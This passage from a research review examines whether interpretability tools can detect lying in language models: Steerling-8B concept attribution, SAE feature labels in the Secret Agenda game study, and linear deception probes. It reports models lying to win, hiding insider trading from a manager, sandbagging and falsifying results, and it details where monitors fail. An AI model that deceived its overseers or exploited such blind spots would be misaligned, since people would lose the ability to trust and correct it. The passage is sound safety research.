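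These concepts all have their own vocabulary, which the method requires because it names each concept from the words it promotes. A concept for SQL, the database language, promotes SQL keywords and is easy to name. A trace of an intent to mislead might promote a few soothing words and be named "reassurance", or it might affect the output so little that its top tokens look like noise. A list of promoted words also lacks the context that passages provide for automatic labels of SAE features, such as who is speaking and what is happening.

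The team's quality checks have the same bias. Computed coherence scores centred on 0.20 to 0.30 for the roughly 100,000 discovered concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones. A language model rated both groups at about 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness, but it based these ratings on the concepts' top tokens and names. A discovered concept that tracked lying accurately could easily get a low rating.

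### Should I put all my savings into one stock?

Guide Labs illustrates attribution with this question, which it put to a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. The model answered that the choice is not easy and listed some considerations. Under "Risk", it wrote that with all your money in one stock, "you face systemic risk", and under "Diversification", it recommended spreading the risk.

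To explain one chunk of the answer, the company adds up each concept's contributions to the logits of the tokens in that chunk. The top concepts were:

| Concept | What it describes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and Danger | subject | 0.017 |
| Investing and Capital Markets | subject | 0.011 |
| Retail Speculative Trading | subject | 0.0094 |
| Small Number Representations | phrasing | 0.0085 |
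| Second-Person Address | phrasing | 0.0064 |

This is a fair account of the answer's topic and phrasing. "Small Number Representations" presumably reflects the numbered list or the "one" in "one stock", and "Second-Person Address" the repeated "you". The company also retrieves the training passages that most resemble the chunk, which here give general advice about investment risk. It warns that these passages are only similar to the output and may not have caused it.

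The answer also misuses the term "systemic risk", which means a threat to a whole market or financial system. The special danger of owning a single stock is that one company may fail. A user might want to know whether the model confused the two risks or knew the difference and misused the term anyway. The list of concepts can't settle this, because risk and investing would be near the top in both cases.

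Suppose instead that a developer had secretly trained the model to promote a certain company's shares, and it replied that one strong stock is safer than most people think. That reply would also be about risk, investing and small investors, and would address the user as "you". The contributions would differ somewhat because the words differ, but nothing in the list would show that the advice served someone other than the user. To show this, the library would need a concept for the model's aim, and the aim would have to be visible in the last hidden state.

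### How much the concepts carry

Guide Labs measures the share of each logit that comes from concepts as

(|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y|) / (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y|).

The share averaged 85.1% on held-out text before mid-training and 87.6% after it, leaving 12.4% for the remainder. The measure pools known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the 87.6% comes from the library. Much of it could come from concepts that nobody has named or checked.

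Because the formula ignores plus and minus signs, concepts can have a high share without determining the result. If known concepts add 5 to a logit, discovered ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1.4, the concepts' share is 10/11.4, or about 88%, although the net score comes entirely from the remainder. There is no evidence that such cancellation happens often. But a lie can depend on one or two words, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about those words.

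Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. But when the company trained a smaller model without a remainder from the start, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and its predictions were worse throughout. The company therefore kept the remainder. These results suggest that the model benefits from this unlabelled channel, at least during training.

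Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects known, labelled concepts in held-out text with an AUROC of 0.962. This score can't be calculated for an unlabelled state, because there are no labels to compare the activations with.

### Steering towards a word list

If a library did contain a concept for deception, a developer might hope to make the model honest by suppressing it. Steerling-8B lets developers suppress concepts directly. To steer the model towards a concept, the developer adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. To suppress a concept, the developer subtracts the direction and also lowers the logits of the words the concept promotes.

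In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steers the model by adding or suppressing topic concepts. The model normally continued the prompt "Things to know before you start" with advice on installing computer games, but adding a concept changed the subject. Nguyen also suppressed a concept for landlord and tenant law in a conversation about an unreturned deposit. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the average rating for the concept's presence from 0.015 to 0.783 out of 2, while text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

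Guide Labs later ran a different test with 72 randomly chosen concepts, again using a language model as the judge. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either rating is low.

| Condition | Concept (0–2) | Quality (0–2) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
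| Before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, because training had not included injected directions. The company therefore added four short phases of steering practice. These helped, but the combined score only matched what a description in the prompt had achieved before.

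The practice phases rewarded the model for raising its activation for the injected concept and for giving more probability to the concept's high-lift words, which are unusually common in chunks with that label. For a concept called "deception", those would be words like "misled" and "forged", so the training would teach the model to write about deception when someone amplified the concept. The judge rates how clearly the concept appears in the text, so an honest essay on fraud could get full marks. Subtracting the concept might then just make the model avoid the subject.

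An outside test found that steering can fail to change a judgement even when the subject is an ordinary topic. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases and asked it to identify patients who needed urgent care. It recognised 51 of the 144 dangerous cases. They then picked the 20 concepts most associated with each type of danger and set their activations to various levels. In the 200 cases written by a physician, the best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed dangers but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had recognised. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

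This test of the architecture isn't decisive. The model Guide Labs had released was a base model, which continues text and isn't trained to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues classified its free-text answers by keywords. They also describe the library as medical, when it is general. Still, they tested whether changing the relevant concepts improves a decision, which is what a developer would care about. Scores for how strongly a topic appears in the text don't measure that.

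### The case for building concepts in

Guide Labs argues that the alternative, taking finished models apart, is worse. Adebayo (2024) writes in *Interpretable Intelligence* that this approach has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. The company's technical paper adds that a probe can find information the model never uses, that SAEs trained from different random starting points yield different features, and that random SAEs do as well as trained ones on some measures. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, a concept's direction is one of the model's parameters, and the concept names stay the same across training runs.

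Guide Labs also expects libraries to grow, eventually to millions of concepts, and hopes that users will be able to add their own. The added parameters seem manageable, since Guide Labs puts the concept module at 4% of an 8-billion-parameter model and estimates that the same module would be under 1% of the largest models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect the labelled concepts more accurately and separate them better from discovered ones, while more training data brings the words that each concept promotes closer to its name. The trend from small models predicted that 91.9% of Steerling-8B's logits would go through concepts, and the actual share was 87.6%.

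This is a strong case for topics. A hospital that wants 5,000 more medical concepts can add them, relabel the text and expect the training to work. A larger library helps with intentions only if someone can label intentions correctly, and the scaling results don't show whether anyone can, because they all use the same Atlas library. Discovered concepts also lack stable names, because each training run forms them anew. If one of them represented an intent to mislead, a developer would have to find it again in every new model.

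A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection. It calls the labelling loss an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model will learn to display the right labels while its decisions depend on something else.

The exact split partly addresses this. If a known concept contributes 0.8 to the logit for "processed", then removing its term while holding everything else fixed, including the remainder ε, lowers that logit by exactly 0.8, so the concept does affect the output. If the model recalculated ε after the change, it would restore the original hidden state and the logit would not move. More importantly, the result applies only to the final step. Computation in earlier layers may already have determined that the model will report success, and "data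 processing" may be active only because the report will contain words about data. The concept would then affect the wording but not the decision, which is close to what the forum writer feared.

Steering has a further problem because it starts before the final step. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers an ordinary language model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. In another experiment, two vectors that each worked for their own task steered the model towards an unrelated task when he added them together. This criticism doesn't apply to the split of the logits, because the concept module makes the last step linear by design. But a direction added at an earlier layer still passes through nonlinear layers, so its name doesn't guarantee its effect.

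No published study appears to have tested Steerling-8B for lying or sycophancy. Guide Labs has shown how to trace and suppress one kind of dangerous content, instructions for explosives. According to Guide Labs' *Introducing Clarity*, its Clarity platform, launched in June 2026, runs on a version of the model trained to follow instructions. This version is much easier to test because researchers can tell it to answer the same factual questions both honestly and falsely. They could train separate probes on the known concepts, the discovered concepts, the remainder and each of the 32 layers. If only the probes on the earlier layers could distinguish lies from honest answers, adding names to the concept module would not be enough to reveal the lies.

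## Secret Agenda: lies that deception-labelled features missed

The simplest way to build a lie detector from feature labels is to search the labels for words like "deception" and monitor the matching features. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ordinary language models by having them play a game where lying helps them win. Most of the SAE features with deception-related automatic labels stayed inactive during the lies, and steering these features didn't make a model honest. Automatic labels, like the labels in Atlas, describe passages of text, so the result bears on whether any list made from texts can be used to identify the state of lying.

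### A game with one useful lie

The game is a version of Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden loyalties. The players are three Liberals, one ordinary Fascist and a Fascist Leader, and the Fascists win as soon as their leader is elected president. The model plays the leader. It receives an invented record of the first five rounds and the start of the sixth, in which three players have nominated it for president and two have directly asked which party it belongs to. It then has to give a speech, and it would probably lose if it told the truth but might win if it claimed to be a Liberal. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but according to the prompt, nobody checks and the new president can pardon offenders.

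The prompt states the model's role, so a false answer is unlikely to be a mistake, although some of the smallest models were too confused about their roles to play the game. Several models also wrote out their reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's "since the system can't verify, you can lie".

All 38 models lied at least once, but this doesn't show that they all lied often. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10. Political language wasn't necessary for lying, since all six models that played a version with Snails and Slugs also lied at least once. Some answers were honest, such as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet announced that it belonged to the Liars in a version with parties called Truthers and Liars.

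The prompt begins by telling the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. The lie is also a normal move in the game, told to players who exist only in the transcript. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, criticise earlier studies for relying on single false statements or on binary choices prompted by a goal. They instead had models play a longer social deduction game, where deception could develop over many moves. Secret Agenda still has the advantage that everyone can agree on which answers are false.

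### What the labelled features did

To look inside, the team used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched its automatic labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation", and compared the results with what happened during the lies:

| Feature | Automatic label | During most of the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | inactive |
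| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | inactive |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | inactive |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | inactive |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | active |

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team reports no activation values and no count of how often each feature was active. In an appendix, they also describe features 14971, 1741 and 5665 as "consistently flagged", which contradicts the main text unless the phrase only means that the keyword search kept finding them.

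Secret Agenda reports that the four inactive features also missed selected lies from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its manager. But GPT-4 wrote those lies and Gemma 2 only processed the text, so a feature that tracked Gemma's own lies should have been inactive.

The feature "secrecy in interactions" was active when models lied, but nobody reports whether it was also active when a model told the truth in the same game. Every player has a hidden role and the game is called Secret Agenda, so secrecy is a topic of the transcript whatever the model answers. A fair control would give the model the same record but make it a Liberal, so that "I am a Liberal" is true. If the feature were just as active then, it would be responding to the game rather than to the lie.

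It is harder to interpret why the other features were inactive. A claim to be a Liberal contains no words about deceit, so a feature that tracks the topic of deception could well miss it. But the rules of the game discuss deception at length, and a topic feature should be active on those. The published results don't separate activations on the rules from activations on the speech. If the features were inactive on both, their labels don't even describe topics well.

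### Turning deception down

For the steering experiments, DeLeeuw and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. On Goodfire's scale, −1 suppresses a feature completely and +1 maximizes it. The team tried more than 100 hand-picked features in the Snails and Slugs version, including features for deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity. With "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1, the leader of the Slugs still claimed to be a Snail. None of the features found by searching for deception made the model honest when suppressed, though suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

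The paper lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features together as far as possible occasionally prevented the lie but left the text barely coherent. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess in the style of a public apology. These were the most readable confessions, but the feature's label is about grammar, so someone looking for a way to control honesty would have had no reason to choose it. "People falling for deception or trickery" was the only feature that could make the model lie on prompts it normally answered honestly.

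The banana comparison shows that the steering tool works, but it isn't quite fair. Suppressing the banana feature removes a subject from the text. The equivalent for deception would be a model that stops talking about deception, but a model that claims to be a Snail already isn't talking about it. To make the model honest, steering has to change which of two claims it makes, and the instruction to win favours the false one. The model might not need the concept of deception to work out which answer wins votes.

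Failed steering does not prove that a feature is useless for detection. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, cites evidence that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for controlling it. By that reasoning, the steering results weaken the claim that these features cause lying, but the features could still indicate when a model is lying.

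Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) had more success with the same kind of feature in the same model. Their paper, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, is mainly about when models claim to be conscious, but it also tests truthfulness. They steered two to four deception and roleplay features at once, from a set that included "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". The steering strengths were 0.4 to 0.6 in either direction, well short of the extremes. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Llama's average score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Suppression gave the better score in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

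The deception-labelled features can therefore affect whether an answer is true. But a model that repeats a misconception may be mistaken rather than dishonest, and strong amplification could make it wrong more often without making it dishonest. The comparison also involves only steered models, so it doesn't show that suppression improves on the model's normal answers. Secret Agenda is a harder test because the model's prompt contains both the correct answer and an instruction that favours the false one.

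### Why insider trading looked easier

DeLeeuw and colleagues had better luck in a different setting, and they got there without searching for deception labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information, gave them to a compressed version of Llama 70B, and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found it without making it, and refusals. They then ranked the SAE features by

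|average activation in trading responses − average activation in refusals|.

The trading responses and the refusals formed separate clusters in two-dimensional plots of the feature activations. The team concludes that unlabelled activations, taken together, may help assess risk even where individual labels fail.

One of the two SAEs came with labels, and the features that best separated the groups were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features probably capture a difference in topic rather than the ethical decision-making that DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest, because a response that makes a trade has to state a quantity and issue an order, and a refusal doesn't. A topic library like Atlas could probably separate the groups too.

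The groups don't separate lies from honest answers either. A model that trades on inside information and admits it breaks the law but doesn't deceive anyone. In the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, the deception came afterwards, in the trader's report to its manager. So the success with insider trading isn't evidence that unlabelled features detect lying. There was also no test on new responses, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with other detectors.

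The team describes its findings as preliminary. It had no budget for computing, it lost some of its records when the chat service HuggingChat closed, and most of its samples are too small for statistical analysis. The finding that deception-labelled features missed lies needs support from other experiments before anyone builds on it.

### Wrong label, right topic or no single feature

The failure has at least three possible explanations. The labels may be wrong. They may be right but refer to the topic of deception rather than the act. Or the model may represent lying across so many features that no single one should be labelled as deception.

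Wrong labels are common enough to take seriously. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that steering with a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" produced a philosopher's voice. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that even high-confidence explanations of neurons had little causal power, and Arad and colleagues, who found that features that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that produce it in the output. Searching automatic labels mostly finds features that respond to the concept, which would explain why a grammar feature improved honesty more than a hundred features whose labels suggested deception.

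But some labels predict what steering will do. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, studied the small model Qwen3-4B with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what a block of the network does to the activations, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one point. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer feed features in later ones. Each of the 100 prompts contained a secret key, an instruction to keep it hidden, and then a request for the key. Lim and colleagues started from words in the prompts such as "private" and "hidden", followed the connections to the output, and kept the 112 features that, when steered, changed whether the model revealed the key.

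Two of these, "secrets/confidentiality" in layer 8 and "Obscuring information" in layer 23, were central to the network of connections, and their labels describe their combined effect well. Pushing both down made the model reveal the key in 100.0% of the cases where it had withheld it, compared with an average of 45.8% for control pairs. Pushing both up made it withhold the key in 17.3% of the cases where it had revealed it, compared with 3.7% for the controls.

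The effect may have nothing to do with deception. Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information because of an explicit instruction, and they count every response without the key as deceptive. An honest refusal such as "I can't share that" would therefore count as deceptive. Only two of the 112 labels contain the word "deception", while dozens contain "secret" or "hidden", as expected from a search that began with those words. Suppressing the features may just make the model ignore the instruction to keep a secret.

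The steering was also strong. The formula for negative steering, x − 5x, sets a feature to −4 times its original activation rather than to zero. When the team increased the ten most frequent features, half of the responses that had withheld the key revealed it. If these features simply controlled secrecy, increasing them should have had the opposite effect.

Still, secrecy features stood out in both studies, which favours the topic explanation because both prompts are full of secrecy, with hidden roles in one and a hidden key in the other. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran the kind of test that would settle the question, but for reasoning instead of deception. They took features that seemed to mark reasoning and inserted a few words associated with each feature into texts that contained no reasoning. Across 22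 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became active. Someone could test "secrecy in interactions" the same way, by adding a few words about hidden roles to an honest speech. If those words activated the feature, it would be useless as a lie detector in any game with secrets.

The evidence on whether lying is spread over many features is mixed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in a Qwen model that could substitute for one another. When they suppressed any one of them, the model still wrote normal recipes and tyre-changing instructions, but suppressing all three reduced these to sentence skeletons filled with placeholders. If several features support lying in the same way, steering them one at a time would fail, as it did in Secret Agenda. Suppressing three together sometimes stopped the lie in that study, but it also wrecked the text,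 so it may have damaged the model's ability to play the game at all, a possibility DeLeeuw and colleagues raise.

By contrast, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes a pattern involving far fewer features. The researchers told a model to answer either truthfully or deceptively, and picked out the two features in each layer whose activations differed most. Some were active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other. This suggests that a few features could capture a deceptive state, if they are found by comparing activations rather than searching labels. But the instructions differed along with the model's honesty, so these features may only reflect which instruction the model received.

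The models may also have told some of these lies without representing them as deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) found that, in guessing games and simulated stock trading, behaviour can look deceptive without the mechanism that people propose for it. But other interventions in the same study gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving. In Secret Agenda, a model could say "I am a Liberal" because Fascist Leaders in such games usually do, without representing what the other players will believe. If that happened, a deception feature that did not activate would be correct.

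The topic explanation has the most support of the three, at least for the secrecy features. It can't fully explain the deception features, which may have stayed inactive even on rules about lying and may well be mislabelled.

### Reading one label or training on many

A detector can combine many weak features into a useful signal. If 25 features were each active in 60% of lies and 40% of honest answers, independently of one another, any one of them would be a poor detector on its own. But a rule that flags an answer when at least 13 are active would catch about 85% of the lies and flag about 15% of the honest answers. Real features overlap, so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

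A trained classifier assigns weights to feature activations, as a linear probe does to raw activations. A feature can get a large weight whatever its label, and one labelled "deception" can get a weight of zero. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained such a classifier on 1,598 features with deception-related descriptions. It reached an AUROC of 0.903, against 0.993 for a classifier trained on raw activations.

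So a set of labels can be useful for narrowing down the candidate features even if each label is unreliable, but examples of lies are still needed to find which candidates track lying. This removes most of the appeal of searching a list for "deception", which was that nobody would have to collect lies first.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, dropped the labels altogether. They trained classifiers on layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B, using either the raw activations or all 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope SAE. The training data were 1,000 examples covering fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the test data were four other kinds of lie. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. This second kind of classifier read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive.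 The table gives the AUROC of each:

| What the model lies about | Raw activations | SAE features | Raw, trained on same kind of lie | SAE, trained on same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own properties, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a question on a hazardous subject | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
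| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE features did about as well as the raw activations. This makes it less likely that the labelled features failed in Secret Agenda because the SAE had lost the relevant information, although Moustafa and colleagues used a different task and possibly a different size of Gemma.

Matching raw activations is a weak result here, though, because the classifiers scored clearly above chance only on the first kind of lie when the training examples came from elsewhere. On the last kind, they usually scored the honest answer higher than the lie. The much better scores in the right-hand columns show that the activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers within one setting. But a classifier trained within one setting may pick up something particular to it, much as the insider-trading features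 picked up quantities and orders. Probes trained directly on lies also have trouble with new settings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso are more optimistic because, in *Among Us*, both SAEs and probes helped to detect deception outside the training data.

With a classifier over thousands of features, people also lose the benefit of readable labels. When it flags an answer, the largest contributions may come from features for formal declarations or quantity fields, and a person couldn't tell from those labels why the answer is suspicious. Individual labels can still give people a lead to investigate, as they have in an audit for a hidden objective, but there a person checks the lead before believing it. An automatic monitor that used only the "deception and betrayal" feature would have missed most of the lies in Secret Agenda.

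## Deception probes: learning from honest and dishonest answers

Researchers can train a lie detector on examples instead of using named features. They record a model's activations in an honest and a dishonest condition, then train a linear probe to tell the two apart. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for kinds of deception that weren't in their training data, such as a simulated trader hiding its insider trading. But in some later tests, similar probes did no better than guessing, or scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. These failures leave it unclear what the probes detect, and whether it is any closer to a state of the model than a topic label is.

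### One sentence under two instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe that much of this work uses. The researchers take a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and enter it as the model's answer twice. One time, the instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other time, the person is deceptive. They record the activations x at each token of the answer, at one layer, and fit w and b so that

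P(dishonest | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

predicts which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false. To score a new answer, they average over its tokens.

The Atlas annotator would give the blue whale sentence the same labels both times, because the words are the same. The probe's label records the condition the model was in, which isn't in the answer. This is an advantage over topic labels, but the researchers only know which condition they set up, and they have to assume that it produced the matching state. With this recipe, the model receives a true sentence that somebody else wrote, so it doesn't even lie during training. The researchers hope that the instruction creates a state that will recur when a model deceives someone on its own initiative.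 But the activations might just carry the topic of the instruction forward. Anyone reading the instruction could label it "dishonesty", and a probe that picked up this topic would separate the training examples perfectly.

### How many false alarms to allow

A probe needs a threshold to flag answers. Researchers often set it so that the probe flags only 1% of ordinary answers, which they presume to be honest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeats the original experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, using 1,000 control examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests. On role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to deceive someone, the probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers.

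Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive. At those rates, the probe would flag about 87 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so only 8% of the flags would be correct.

Even a probe with a higher AUROC can have a much lower detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying sessions at a 2% false alarm rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% at a 1% rate. The sessions came from Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash and took the activations from there. The probe therefore detected how GLM-4.7-Flash processes a record of falsification, not Gemini's state while falsifying.

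### A probe for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

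They conclude that these probes capture an intent to deceive rather than particular content, since replacing one set of facts with another hardly matters. This is evidence that the probes aren't detecting the subject of the answer. But they could be detecting the instruction's wording rather than intent, because a probe that detected only the wording would also depend mostly on it. The shares also depend on how widely each factor varied. The team wrote 57 new instruction pairs with Claude's help, but tried only layers 20, 25 and 31.

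Sixteen of the new pairs each targeted one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. The team tested these probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers. The table compares the standard probe with the best specialised probe on five of those datasets. Three of the five come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say when they have no reason to lie.

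| Test | Standard probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a falsehood, on instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by an earlier lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Across all ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689, the best single probe 0.721, and the best specialised probe for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is inflated because the team chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores. Natarajan and colleagues therefore split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked it on the other. It came first again in 45% of the trials, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe for that type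 beat the standard one in 12 cases, but was among the top three in only 8.

The team recommends that a developer decide which kinds of deception matter most and train a probe for each. This seems sensible, but like a fixed concept library, it covers only what somebody has thought of. The 16 types also may not be that distinct. Scores from the six probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so these probes probably detect much the same thing.

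In one of the team's examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe for overt lies correctly classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe responds to answers that depart from what the role requires.

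### The lies that probes miss

In Liars' Bench (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues collected lies told by open-weight models and sorted them by the model's reason for lying and the subject of the lie. They found that detectors that work on one kind of lie often fail on another, especially when the lie isn't evident from the transcript. In the comparison with SAE features, which covered four of these kinds, probes for Gemma 2 27B did clearly better than chance only when the model lied about its own properties, such as whether it was human.

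Moustafa and colleagues found an even sharper contrast on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. A probe about two-thirds of the way through the network had an AUROC of 0.84 for lies about the model's own properties, but only 0.13 for false denials that it knew how to do something hazardous. At the default threshold, the probe caught 99% of the lies about the model's properties and none of the false denials. Kretschmar and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.12 for the same kind of denial on Llama 3.3 70B, so the result isn't unique to Mistral.

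Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.87, but only someone who already knew which kind of lie to expect would know when to reverse them. As on Gemma, a probe trained on the same kind of lie did much better, scoring 0.95. Some of the other failures may be due to errors in the benchmark. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports wrongly labelled examples in the benchmark's scenarios about harmful requests.

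Training probes on more varied lies didn't fix the problem. Moustafa and colleagues compared probes trained on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of all three. The best training set depended on the test and the layer, and it was never the mixture. Using a more complicated classifier didn't consistently help either.

### One direction or several?

If lying always moved the activations in the same direction, one good probe would be enough. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this idea and three alternatives on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The first alternative is a subspace, in which deception takes several directions that a probe has to read together. The second is a cone, in which deceptive activations contain a sum

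Σ aᵢvᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0,

so that deception can push forwards along each direction vᵢ but never backwards. The third is that probes only measure uncertainty. A model has to choose among more possible continuations when it makes something up, which might raise the entropy of its next token, H = −Σ p log p.

Uncertainty was the easiest explanation to rule out. The correlation between probe scores and entropy never exceeded 0.454, and removing the part of the scores that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

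To test whether a single direction represents deception, Kumar reduced the activations to their first k principal components, the k directions along which they vary most. With one component, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. Using five or more recovered most of the signal. Kumar takes this as evidence against a single direction, but an ordinary linear probe is one direction, w, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The test therefore shows only that deception is not the direction along which activations vary most.

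Testing whether probes transfer between settings gives better evidence. Probes trained in one setting failed in others, and Kumar found that a poor choice of layer didn't explain the failure. No subspace was distinguishable from what shuffled labels would produce, so Kumar suggests that deception is spread over many features too weak to notice individually. The headline findings neither confirm nor rule out the cone.

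Other studies do find something in common between settings. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to 48 neutral prompts, so that models whose activations have different dimensions can be compared. A detector built this way on Qwen could recognise deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two other model families. The transfer was weaker when the researchers matched the lengths of the answers, so part of it may have come from length.

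*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares the deception a model produces when instructed with the deception it produces without instruction. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, whereas about 0.011 would be expected for unrelated directions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but probes trained on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception. This is a problem for the standard method, which trains probes on instructed deception to detect spontaneous deception.

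The most plausible reading is that different kinds of deception share a component, but that a probe trained on one kind also relies heavily on peculiarities of its training examples. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tries to separate the two. A language model looked at the examples that activated each principal component most and least, and judged whether they suggested a form of deception that would carry over to new settings. Keeping only the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best possible selection on reports about insider trading, and 25% of the gap on deliberate underperformance. As with Cundy and Gleave's deception-labelled features, descriptions based on texts helped narrow the candidates.

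Kumar also tested whether probes still work when the style changes, using eight styles that included pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. According to a published summary of the paper, the probe for the largest model fell from an almost perfect score to an average of 0.485. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on the other four. Much of the fragility therefore comes from narrow training data. But the dishonest examples still came from instructions to be dishonest, so the new probes could still be detecting the instruction. Also, according to the summary, in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples the model may have given a correct answer despite the instruction to lie.

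### Deceiving with a true sentence

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) argues that a detector for false statements will miss a good deal of deception. He uses the perjury case of Samuel Bronston as an example. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it led the lawyer to believe that Bronston had never had a personal account, when in fact he had.

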